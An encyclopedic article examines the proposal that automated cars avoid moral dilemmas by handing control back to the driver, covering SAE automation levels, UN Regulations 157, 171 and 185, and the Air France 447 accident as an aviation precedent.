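# Handing Control Back to the Driver as a Way for Automated Cars to Avoid Moral Dilemmas

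## The proposal, its premises and the terms it uses

An automated car can do some or all of the driving for at least part of a trip. Since the 2010s, much of the ethical debate about such cars has been about whom the software should steer towards when the car cannot avoid hitting somebody. Some designers and commentators answer that the software never has to make this choice. They say the car should drive itself only in conditions it can handle and return control to the human when it meets something it cannot resolve.

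SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which supplies most of the field's vocabulary, describes a simple case of handing control back to the driver. A car is driving itself through a traffic jam on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat does not have to watch the road; suppose she is reading. When the queue reaches a crash, the system sounds an alert because it can follow slow traffic but cannot find a way around the wreckage. She takes the wheel and steers past without having to stop.

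### Levels of automation and the vocabulary of handover

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, of which Level 5 is the highest. According to Auto.cz's *Autonomní řízení úrovně 5 je utopie, víme to od začátku, říká inženýr*, a German scale of 2012 stopped at what is now Level 4, and SAE added Level 5 in 2014. Gabriel Seiberth, who manages the electronics business of the engineering firm EDAG, calls Level 5 the logical upper limit of the taxonomy and says nobody intended it as a target for carmakers.

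The table paraphrases the short descriptions in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026 revision). The examples follow the 2021 edition.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; at most a momentary intervention | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises all the time | Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead |
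| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises all the time and steps in when necessary | A motorway feature that holds both lane and distance |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | May look away, but must take over after an alert or an obvious vehicle fault | A traffic-jam feature on a motorway |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions and reaches a safe state by itself | Need not drive | A driverless taxi in one part of a city |
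| 5 | Does all the driving wherever and whenever a person could | Need not drive | A hypothetical car that can fetch relatives from any airport |

A level describes the feature in use, so the same car can run at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 2 once the traffic speeds up. It also describes the role that the designers assign to the human, whatever the human does. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver but is neglecting that role.

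The proposal applies mainly to Level 3, where the system drives without anyone watching it but relies on a person to step in. At Level 2 the driver is always in charge, while a Level 4 car may let a passenger take the wheel but must be able to cope if no one does. Regulators are still writing rules around the Level 3 arrangement. China's mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4, which takes effect in July 2027, still requires a ready driver in Level 3 cars, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

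The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road. It includes keeping a safe distance from a braking lorry, but not choosing where to go.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which an automated system is meant to work, such as road type, speed, weather, light and area. One of SAE's examples is a feature that works only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Another is a lorry that may drive itself only by day, and only between a seaport and a distribution centre 30 miles away. The limits of a domain can be imprecise. A Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines may get through a short stretch of faded paint by using a digital map or following the car in front. If the lines stay faded for longer, it signals the driver to take over.

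That call is the *takeover request*, the system's signal for the human to resume driving. SAE calls it a "request to intervene", and UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, uses "transition demand". The alert in the traffic jam is an example. The *time budget* is the time between the request and the moment the system stops driving or the car reaches the hazard.

In a *fallback*, a human takes over from a system that cannot go on, or the system itself brings the car to a safer state. The reader who steers around the crash is performing the fallback. When a Level 4 car develops a fault in a city centre, the system performs the fallback by switching on the hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder, parking and calling for help. The parked car is then in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state for when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 3 system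 may also manage this where there is an empty shoulder beside the car, but it cannot guarantee to do so everywhere in its domain, so it needs a person who can take over.

SAE does not require that person to monitor the road, but she must be *receptive*, which means able to turn her attention reliably to an alert, as people notice a ringing telephone without having watched it. She must also respond to obvious faults that trigger no alert. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, SAE expects her to feel it and guide the car to the shoulder.

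### Three meanings of "unresolvable"

Talk of situations that a car "cannot resolve" runs together three different things:

- (a) Confusion: the system does not know what to do, as at badly marked roadworks.
- (b) An unavoidable collision: nothing the car can still do will prevent a crash.
- (c) A moral dilemma: every action still open to the car harms someone, and the options differ in who is harmed.

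Confusion need not involve a coming collision. SAE International describes a driverless Level 4 car that comes upon unannounced roadworks inside its domain. The software finds no way through, so the car signals to a worker at a remote site, who draws a new path around the construction, and the car completes its trip. The car could wait for as long as the worker needed. (A Level 3 car would turn to the person in the driver's seat for the same kind of help.)

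Confusion also doesn't have to involve a moral dilemma. In another of SAE's examples, a car stops because it detects an object in its lane that looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the system to drive on. The software had misjudged the object, but it never had to choose whom to harm, because it could stop without harming anyone.

A collision can be unavoidable without the software being confused about what to do. Suppose a lorry sheds a steel beam 20 metres in front of a car travelling at 100 km/h between two barriers. Under hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 48 metres to stop, so it will hit the beam. It should still brake as hard as possible, because only the people in the car are at risk and a slower impact is better for them. The case becomes a moral dilemma only if we take away one barrier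 and put a motorcyclist in the next lane, so that braking injures the people in the car and swerving injures the motorcyclist. Even then the software might not be confused, since a programmer could have given it a rule for this situation.

Engineers designed handover mainly for cases where the system fails or cannot interpret its surroundings. In SAE's definition, the fallback follows either a system failure or an exit from the operational design domain, and an imminent collision is not in itself either of these. From Level 3 upwards, the system is itself responsible for avoiding crashes and reducing their severity, and SAE counts urgent, safety-critical responses as normal operation. The proposal therefore extends a procedure designed for situations such as crash scenes and faded lane lines to choices about whom to harm.

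Emergency systems that brake or steer when a human driver fails to act are already on the market. They engage just before a crash, sometimes only to make it less severe. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* observes that these systems could conceivably face the same dilemmas that people imagine for automated cars.

### Where the worry came from

The fear that programmers would have to choose victims came from the trolley problem in moral philosophy, which goes back to a 1967 paper by Philippa Foot and later work by Judith Jarvis Thomson. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, describes its two standard cases. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless an observer diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Bridge, the observer can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The numbers are the same, yet most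 philosophers think it permissible to divert the trolley, while most laypeople think it wrong to push the man. Philosophers use such pairs to find out what, besides the number of deaths, makes a killing wrong. The cases are deliberately artificial because, as the World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) explains, this lets us set aside practical questions such as whether the trolley could have stopped in time.

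During the 2010s writers adapted the trolley problem to automated cars, replacing the trolley with a car and the observer with the car's software. Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021) say in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* that the problem has dominated the debate ever since, and they list treatments of it in *Science*, *Scientific American* and the publications of the main engineering and computing societies. The Moral Machine, an online experiment at MIT, asked the public whom a car should spare. Noothigattu and colleagues built a decision procedure from the answers, and Islam and Rashid proposed a "crash-optimization" program that takes the number, age and gender of the people at risk as inputs. According to *How to regulate moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars*, the trolley problem also shaped the German Ethics Commission report that prepared the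 way for Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving. Philosophers still dispute whether trolley cases matter for real cars, but designers would understandably like to avoid writing a program that takes a pedestrian's age into account.

### The argument for handing over

The proposal offers a way to avoid it. Put as an argument, it runs:

1. A car that drives itself only in conditions it can handle will rarely meet a moral dilemma.
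2. The system can recognise in time that it is about to meet something it cannot resolve.
3. A human can take over safely in the time left.
4. It is better that a human makes the choice than that software does.

Therefore, designers need not program a choice between harms.

Some engineers have argued for a decade that dilemmas will be rare. The title of Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) sums up their position. On this view, a car in a trolley problem went wrong earlier, by driving too fast or in the wrong place. A blog post called *Yikes* gives some of the reasons. One is that automated cars will drive conservatively. Another concerns brake failure, which is often how imagined dilemmas begin. Designers now commonly fit two independent braking systems, and the car can test them every time it slows down. The post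 even claims that the brake-failure scenario will never happen to such a car. The argument above requires only that dilemmas be rare, and it leaves the remaining cases to the human.

In those cases the system has to detect the problem in advance. Holstein and colleagues cite Johansson and Nilsson for the view that a self-driving car should never be as unprepared as the trolley problem supposes, because it can adjust its behaviour early using data about the road and its own condition. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second, so the system must recognise a problem some 280 metres ahead to give the driver ten seconds' notice. The conclusion follows only if "something it cannot resolve" includes moral dilemmas as well as roadworks, so the system must also detect that a choice between people may be coming while there is still time to hand that choice to the driver.

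SAE says that a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the takeover request, and that the person should then resume driving or bring the car to a safe stop. For the proposal to work, a driver who has taken over safely must not only have both hands on the wheel but also have looked around and understood enough of the scene for her next action to count as a choice.

The preference for a human choice rests largely on the idea that a programmed choice is premeditated. A driver who swerves in a panic is only reacting, while a programmer who specifies in advance whom to hit has planned the collision, perhaps years earlier. In the World Economic Forum's *How self-driving cars can crash ethically* (2016), the philosopher Patrick Lin remarks that a programmed collision is premeditated and wonders whether it would be legal. Lin draws a different lesson from this. As Roff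 reports, he holds that programmers have the time to get the answer right and so bear more responsibility for bad outcomes, and he defends trolley cases as a way of working out what to program. Someone who wants to hand the choice to the driver has to explain why the programmer's extra time is a reason for the programmer not to make the choice.

One can accept some of these premises without the others. An engineer who thinks that dilemmas will be rare enough to ignore could build a Level 4 car and do without the driver altogether. Others want to keep a human in control for reasons that have little to do with choosing between victims. Banks, Shaw and Large, in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, review research on drivers of partly automated cars and conclude that the driver must stay "in the loop" at all times. That is stricter than the proposal, which lets the driver read until the alert sounds.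 They worry that systems rely on drivers who may be badly prepared to step in. They also accept that automation would bring its full benefits only if the driver were completely removed from the task, and that the car would then have to make the moral judgements itself.

Seiberth's reasons are closer to the case of the crash scene on the motorway. In an interview reported by Auto.cz, he says that new situations never stop arising, and that in a fleet of ten million cars even an extremely rare event will happen to somebody every day. People cope by generalising and drawing analogies from experience, which he thinks current AI systems cannot do. He therefore favours combining human and machine at Levels 2 and 3, where the machine makes up for a tired, distracted or drunk driver. This argument supports handing over control when the software cannot interpret a situation, but it has little bearing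 on who should choose between two victims. Seiberth is also concerned that people get used to the technology, stop paying attention to the road, and may not be able to turn back to it quickly enough.

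## How cars hand control back to the driver

### Level 2: the driver is responsible throughout

Regulators share Seiberth's worry that drivers will get used to the technology and stop watching the road. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the requirements a Level 2 system must meet before a carmaker can sell it in countries that apply the regulation. According to its introduction, the better a system works, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it, and some may mistake it for a fully automated one. Many of the requirements therefore concern the driver's hands and eyes, and the car has to monitor both.

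Suppose a driver on a motorway keeps her hands on the wheel but starts reading a message on her phone. Within five seconds, the system must warn her to look at the road. If she keeps reading, it must step up the warning within three more seconds, with a sound or a vibration. Within another five seconds, it must tell her to take over the steering immediately. If she still does not react, the system must treat her as unavailable and begin bringing the car to a safe stop within ten seconds of first stepping up the warning. She can read for about 18 seconds at most before this happens. A manufacturer may shorten the sequence or skip stages.

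A separate sequence of warnings applies when the driver takes her hands off the wheel. The system must prompt her to put them back after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that she is watching the road, and it must escalate the prompt within ten more seconds. The 2024 text left paragraphs blank for later rules on hands-off driving. If a driver lets the car stop itself more than once, she has to restart the car before she can use the system again.

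Cameras can show where a driver is looking, but UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly assess whether her mind is on the road. A driver who stares ahead while thinking about an argument with her boss would be judged attentive. A glance back at the road may count as renewed attention after as little as a fifth of a second, though the manufacturer must have some way of dealing with a driver who repeatedly looks up and then down again.

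The system can also reach the limits of what it can handle while the driver is fully attentive. Regulation 171 calls these limits "system boundaries". When a Level 2 system detects that it is approaching one, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time", which the regulation does not specify in seconds. If the car has already crossed the boundary, the system must notify the driver immediately, go into stand-by and withdraw its help in a way the driver can control.

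The system cannot detect some boundaries. The manufacturer must list these and explain to the approval authority why being unable to detect them does not make the system unsafe. The proposal's second premise was that the system can recognise in time the situations it cannot resolve. Regulators do not rely on this premise at Level 2, because they expect the driver to be watching anyway.

That expectation also explains why disengaging transfers control but not responsibility. Under Regulation 171 the system assists the driver and never replaces her, so she is in charge of the car for the whole trip. When the steering assistance cuts out in a bend, her hands have to do work that the motor was doing a moment earlier. But she already had the duty to watch the bend and to correct the car if the motor got it wrong. A Level 2 system therefore cannot hand a moral choice to the driver, since in the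 eyes of the regulators the choice was hers before the alert sounded. (How courts divide the blame after a crash is another matter.)

Even a Level 2 system must not simply disengage when a crash is coming. UNECE requires the system to aim to avoid a collision it detects, or at least reduce its severity. The car must also have automatic emergency braking, which the Level 2 system must not suppress.

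### Level 3: where the car may drive and whom it must watch

The driver in the motorway jam, who was reading when the queue reached a crash, was using a Level 3 system. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs one kind of Level 3 system, automated lane keeping, in which the car stays in its lane and controls its speed for long periods without help. Its introduction describes it as a first regulatory step for automated driving in traffic. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amended version, in force since January 2023, allows speeds up to 130 km/h and lets suitably equipped cars change lanes.

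The system may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier or other separation between the two directions of traffic. In practice, this means motorways and similar roads. To go faster than 60 km/h, the system must also be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so that it can reach a hard shoulder instead of stopping in fast traffic.

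The car's permitted speed depends on the range of its sensors. A system with a maximum speed of 60 km/h must be able to detect what is ahead to a distance of at least 46 metres. For 100 km/h the minimum is 90 metres, and for 130 km/h it is 150 metres. In rain or on a slippery road, the system must slow the car to suit how far it can detect objects and how hard it can brake. Whatever the speed, it must be able to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blockage in its lane without the driver's help.

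The system can switch on only if the driver is in her seat with her belt fastened and the car is on a permitted road in suitable conditions. The system must also have checked itself for faults, and a data recorder must be working. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the system must generally issue a takeover request immediately. If the driver leaves her seat, it issues the request after one second.

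The car must also check that the driver is available to drive, which is much less demanding than the Level 2 requirement that she watch the road. The United Nations lists blinking, closed eyes, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the driving controls as examples of what a system can monitor. At least two such signs must each have shown within the last 30 seconds that she is available. A driver reading a novel will pass this check because she blinks and turns pages. If the check fails, the system must warn her, and if she does not respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep could therefore in theory sleep for 45 seconds before the request comes, although a manufacturer may make the check stricter.

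### From the takeover request to the stop

Regulation 157 distinguishes two kinds of event that make a takeover request necessary. A *planned event* is known to the system in advance, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route. An *unplanned event* is unknown in advance but likely to happen at some point. The regulation's examples are roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. System failures also trigger a request.

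For a planned event, such as an exit, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can stop before the event if she never responds. It must give her at least ten seconds, during which it travels about 361 metres at 130 km/h. It then needs about 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the system should normally use at this stage. If it holds its speed until it starts braking, it must therefore alert her more than half a kilometre before the exit.

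For an unplanned event, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the event. The sequence then runs as follows.

| Time after the takeover request | What the system does |
|---|---|
| At once | Shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel, adds a sound or a vibration, switches off any film or game on the car's own screens, and keeps driving |
| After 4 seconds at the latest | Steps up the warning and includes something the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still |
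| After 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre if she has not taken over, and switches on the hazard lights |
| When the car has stopped | Switches itself off, leaves the hazard lights on, and stays off until she restarts the car |

Regulation 157 requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, where SAE specifies "at least several seconds". After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start immediately. While waiting for the driver, the car may slow down but should not stop unless the situation requires it. In the traffic-jam example, the crash might require the car to stop, and the driver could then put down her book and look around while the car stood still.

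The ten seconds do not guarantee ten seconds of clear road. If the sensors pick up a blocked lane 90 metres ahead at 100 km/h, the car would reach it in little more than three seconds without braking. But the system has to brake for the obstacle while the request is running, so the driver's task is to find a way past it. The safety of the arrangement in this case depends on the car's ability to stop by itself. (How long drivers take to respond is a separate, experimental question.)

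The driver can take over by pressing the switch that turns the system off, which must either be on the steering wheel or work only while she is holding the wheel. She can also steer forcefully enough to override the system, or use the pedals while holding the wheel. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel is enough, provided the system confirms that she is attentive. It checks whether she is looking at the road ahead or the mirrors, or has turned her head towards the driving task. This prevents a driver from cancelling the request by putting a hand on the wheel while still reading, but it cannot establish that she has understood what she sees.

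After the driver takes over, the car may not automatically switch to a Level 2 mode that keeps steering. The United Nations does allow a corrective steering aid that fades out as the driver gets used to steering again, and emergency braking stays on.

If the driver does not respond, the system carries out the minimal risk manoeuvre. It must stop the car where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, for example on the hard shoulder or in a refuge area. A car that cannot change lanes will stop in its own lane. Stopping in the middle lane of a motorway may be dangerous even when it is the safest option available, which is why regulators speak of minimising risk rather than eliminating it.

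### An imminent collision stays with the system

When a collision is imminent, Regulation 157 requires the system to carry out an *emergency manoeuvre*, which it can do without waiting for the driver. A collision is imminent when the car cannot avoid hitting another road user or an obstacle by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. At 100 km/h, this applies to a stationary obstacle less than about 77 metres ahead. The system brakes as hard as necessary, up to the full power of the brakes, and may steer around the danger where appropriate.

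The regulation lists a falling load among the unplanned events. If a steel beam lands on the road 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h, and the system detects it at that distance, moderate braking is enough to stop. The system slows down and, if it cannot get past the beam by itself, asks the driver to take over. If the beam lands 20 metres ahead, a collision is imminent and the system must brake with full force. It may also alert the driver, but it must not wait for her to respond before braking.

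The United Nations requires the system to avoid certain collisions. If the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, the system must stop in time, unless that car has just cut in too close. It must avoid a vehicle that cuts in from the next lane if the movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and left enough room. At up to 60 km/h, it must also avoid a pedestrian who crosses in clear view, even though pedestrians should not be on such a road.

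Paragraph 5.2.5.4 covers collisions outside this list. The system may not be able to avoid all of them, but it must not deactivate or unreasonably switch its control strategy in such a situation. A system that can no longer prevent a crash must therefore keep braking and steering as well as it can. Switching off half a second before impact so that the driver was formally in control would breach the rule.

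A driver can normally override the system, but during an emergency manoeuvre it may delay switching off until the danger of a collision has passed. It may also weaken or suppress her input if it has detected that this input is about to cause a crash, for example if she grabs the wheel in fright and pulls towards a lorry in the next lane. This is close to the opposite of the proposal, in which the human takes charge when the situation becomes desperate.

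Regulation 157 therefore uses handover for confusion, the first of the three meanings of "unresolvable". The system issues a takeover request when it encounters missing lane markings or roadworks, but it must still handle an unavoidable collision itself.

The regulation never uses the term "moral dilemma", but its rule on imminent collisions covers such cases. A car that can still prevent a collision by braking gently is not in a dilemma. If gentle braking would not be enough, the collision counts as imminent and the system has to deal with it. Manufacturers must declare the types of situation that lead to a takeover request, and one of them could conceivably include situations in which the car may soon have to choose between people. But such a request would help only if it came early, when the car could usually avoid the choice by slowing down.

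Brake failure is a harder case because a handover and a dangerous situation could coincide. Regulation 157 classes it as a severe vehicle failure. The minimal risk manoeuvre may then begin at once, without the ten-second wait, and the system must aim to enable a safe transfer of control to the driver. However, the rules on emergency manoeuvres still apply, and the system must use whatever braking and steering it has left. A handover would also do little to help the driver, who would receive a car with failed brakes.

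The regulation settles one kind of dilemma in advance. A car that swerves across a lane marking in an emergency must not cause a collision with another road user in its path. The swerve must also be at least as safe as braking, both for the people in the car and for everybody else. In the earlier example, where a beam blocks the lane and a motorcyclist is riding in the next one, the car must stay in its lane and brake rather than swerve into the motorcyclist to spare its own passengers. The rule is general and doesn't mention victims or numbers, but a programmer who implements it still specifies in advance who bears the risk.

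The car's data recorder must log each takeover request, with the reason for it, and separately log the start and end of each emergency manoeuvre. After a crash, investigators can then see whether the system requested a takeover, began to brake by itself, or did both.

### The global rules of June 2026

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on motorway-like roads. On 24 June 2026 the UNECE forum adopted much broader rules, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules cover roads from motorways to complex city streets and require vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The forum also amended about ninety older regulations,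 partly to accommodate vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. Nobody can take over such a vehicle in the ordinary way, so the proposal cannot apply to it.

The rules come in two parallel texts because the member countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's approvals of vehicle types. The other text falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries with other ways of certifying cars, such as the United States. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rule-making, lists this text as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for public comments on the draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), partly to learn how the text could relate to future American rules.

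Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice on 30 July that gives the member countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, in late January 2027. Connected Automated Driving had expected it to take about a month to enter into force.

The new framework separates automated driving features that have a *fallback user* (ADSF-1) from those that do not (ADSF-2), according to an entry on one of the drafters' working documents in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A fallback user is a person who must be ready to take over when the system asks, so ADSF-1 corresponds roughly to Level 3 and ADSF-2 to Level 4. The rules for ADSF-1 include a check that the user is ready. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters settled on a phrase about gaze directed to "the driving task relevant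 area". This resembles the attentiveness check in Regulation 157, which also depends on where the driver is looking.

When a system cannot continue and no human takes over, it must bring the vehicle to a *mitigated risk condition*. This term replaces "minimal risk condition" and is arguably more accurate, since stopping in a live traffic lane reduces the risk but does not make it minimal. The May edits to the global technical regulation also specify a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in a table that covers this fallback, the same figure Regulation 157 uses for its minimal risk manoeuvre.

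An explanatory passage in an earlier draft implied that features with and without a fallback user would reach the mitigated risk condition in different ways. In April 2026 the experts recommended deleting it because, GlobalAutoRegs reports, their group had not fully explored those differences and preferred to leave them to the next phase of work. The drafters have therefore only partly settled what a car should do when its fallback user fails to respond, and how much this should differ from what a driverless car does.

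Manufacturers will have to do much of the work of deciding how much time a driver needs to take back control. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after the cars are on the road, and a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A carmaker that counts on a fallback user will presumably have to show in its safety case that ordinary customers can fill that role. This approach leaves room for better designs, but two manufacturers may reach different conclusions about how much time is enough.

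### The shrinking European market for Level 3

While regulators were extending the rules, carmakers stopped offering the two best-known Level 3 systems in Europe. Mercedes-Benz had offered Drive Pilot in Germany since 2022, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h. BMW had added Personal Pilot L3 to its 7 Series in 2024, with a limit of 60 km/h. In 2026 Mercedes-Benz paused Drive Pilot and BMW dropped its system, reportedly because of weak demand and high costs.

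The conditions of use probably contributed to the weak demand. A system that works only on motorways, and only in traffic jams if it is limited to 60 km/h, gives the driver a few chances a week to read, and she must still be ready to take over. The carmaker has to pay for sensors and for backup braking and steering that can control the car during the ten-second handover and any stop that follows. Both companies still sell Level 2 systems, which can help on many more roads because the driver supervises them. Buyers of these cars therefore remain responsible for any moral choices throughout the time they are driving.

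American manufacturers still plan to introduce Level 3 systems. General Motors plans to let drivers take their eyes off the road on motorways from 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. Ford has announced a Level 3 system for the same year, for a new family of cheaper electric cars.

China issued its first Level 3 permits in December 2025, for one model from Changan and one from Arcfox, a BAIC brand. The Changan car may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic on designated roads in Chongqing. The Arcfox may do so at up to 80 km/h on designated roads in Beijing.

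## How aircraft autopilots hand control back to pilots

Airliners are the obvious precedent for handing control back to the driver. When an autopilot loses the information it needs, it disconnects and leaves the crew to fly. But aviation relies on this handover mainly where the crew can expect to have time, and it has other arrangements for emergencies that leave only seconds.

### What an autopilot does and when it disconnects

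An autopilot steers an aircraft towards targets that the pilots choose, such as a heading, an altitude or a route. A companion system, the autothrust, adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed. The pilots are supposed to check that the aircraft is following the targets, so the division of work resembles Level 2 more than Level 3.

The details differ between aircraft. The Airbus A330 has three separate systems for measuring airspeed, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The autopilot's computers compare the three measurements and ignore one that differs too much from the other two. If no two agree, the autopilot disconnects. Autopilots also disconnect when an aircraft exceeds certain limits, such as a bank angle of about 45 degrees on many Airbus types.

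When an autopilot disconnects by itself, it stops flying the aircraft immediately, whereas a Level 3 car normally keeps driving while it waits for the driver. The crew hears an alarm known as the "cavalry charge" and sees a warning light and a red message. If the autothrust disconnects as well, the engines stay at their last setting, and a chime sounds every five seconds until a pilot takes over the thrust. The flight director, a pair of crossed bars that show the pilots where to steer, may also disappear.

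The same fault can change how the aircraft responds to its pilots. An A330 pilot moves a small sidestick, and computers translate the movement into positions of the control surfaces, following rules that Airbus calls *control laws*. Under *normal law*, the computers block commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. One of these limits is on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing *stalls*, losing much of its lift. Under normal law, an A330 cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

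Some of these protections depend on a reliable airspeed. If the flight-control computers' last two speed measurements disagree, or if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second, they switch to *alternate law*. The aircraft then warns of a stall but no longer protects against one. In the version of alternate law that follows a loss of reliable airspeed data, the aircraft also responds differently when the pilot banks it. (Under *direct law*, the next step down, the stick sets the position of the control surfaces directly and all the protections are lost.) A pilot who takes over after such a fault therefore has to hand-fly an aircraft that has just become easier to mishandle.

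### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Around 02:00 UTC, the captain took a routine rest break, leaving two copilots at the controls. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet near a belt of tropical storms. The copilot who was flying had been uneasy about the weather ahead and had repeatedly suggested climbing above the cloud.

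Ice crystals then probably blocked the *Pitot probes*, the forward-facing tubes whose pressure readings the aircraft uses to calculate its speed. The table is based on the BEA's reconstruction from the flight recorders.

| Time (UTC) | Since disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 s | The autopilot disconnects, then the autothrust. The copilot who is flying says "I have the controls" and raises the nose. |
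| 2:10:16 | 11 s | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | 31 s | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again. The aircraft is at about 37,000 feet and still climbing. |
| 2:10:51 | 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The copilot who is flying applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
| 2:11:42 | 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The aircraft has stalled and is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
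| 2:14:17 | 4 min 12 s | The ground-proximity warning sounds. |
| 2:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea. Nobody survives. |

When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was in level flight at a normal speed with both engines working. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. Neither copilot called for the Airbus procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which the crew sets the nose at a known angle and the engines at a known thrust. With these settings, an aircraft will fly safely even if nobody knows its speed.

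According to the BEA, the alarm alerted the crew to a problem without identifying it. The loss of airspeed readings was much less noticeable than the cavalry charge alarm, so the crew first noticed that the autopilot had disconnected. Within two seconds the aircraft had rolled about eight degrees to the right. The copilot who was flying became absorbed in levelling the wings, and his stick movements were too large for an aircraft at that height. He also pulled the nose up, possibly because the blocked probes had made his altimeter show a false loss of about 300 feet. The investigators found his first reaction fairly easy to understand, but could only offer possible explanations for why he kept pulling.

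The investigators blamed surprise as one of the main causes of that first reaction. Crews concentrate less during cruise, when little happens, and the BEA judged that any crew would have been startled. It did not treat these pilots as unusually weak. In seventeen similar events it examined, the crews had also struggled to analyse the situation and had rarely used the procedure. Many had heard the stall warning and thought it inconsistent with everything else. The aircraft in these events landed, which counts in favour of handover, but the crews' difficulties count against it and suggest that they often got through without a correct diagnosis.

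The copilots had trained for a different version of the problem. Both had practised a loss of airspeed in a simulator during the previous months, but without the stream of fault messages that appeared on the night. Crews had learned the emergency steps for low altitude, where the danger is hitting the ground, and had little practice in flying by hand at cruising height.

The displays made the situation worse. The crew received no message that their speed readings were unreliable, although the computers had switched to alternate law because of events like the icing of several probes. One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which could have led the pilots to fear flying too fast. The flight director's bars disappeared and reappeared on their own, and at times pointed upwards. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The BEA cites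 research suggesting that people under a heavy workload can fail to register an alarm that conflicts with what they see.

The stall warning was also confusing. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning, even though the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

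Having a second pilot helped less than one might expect. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend, but he was also reading out messages and trying to identify the fault. At night and in cloud, he could not easily see how his colleague was moving the sidestick. At one point he took control, but his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so.

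### Bainbridge's "ironies"

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) had described much of this problem a quarter of a century earlier in *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about operators in industrial plants but drew some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but then leave those same operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These include dealing with abnormal conditions, which are the hardest cases.

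Automation also erodes the manual skills an operator needs for those cases, because skills decline without practice. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again. Beginners tend to make a process swing back and forth around its target, and they cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. The copilot's struggle to level the wings looks rather like this. Yet someone who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

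A person taking over control also needs to know the current situation. In Bainbridge's account, an operator who runs a plant by hand carries a picture of what it has been doing and is about to do. That picture takes time to build, and operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to acquire it. Someone who has to act quickly without it can use only minimal information. Having people watch the machine all the time does not solve the problem, because even a motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

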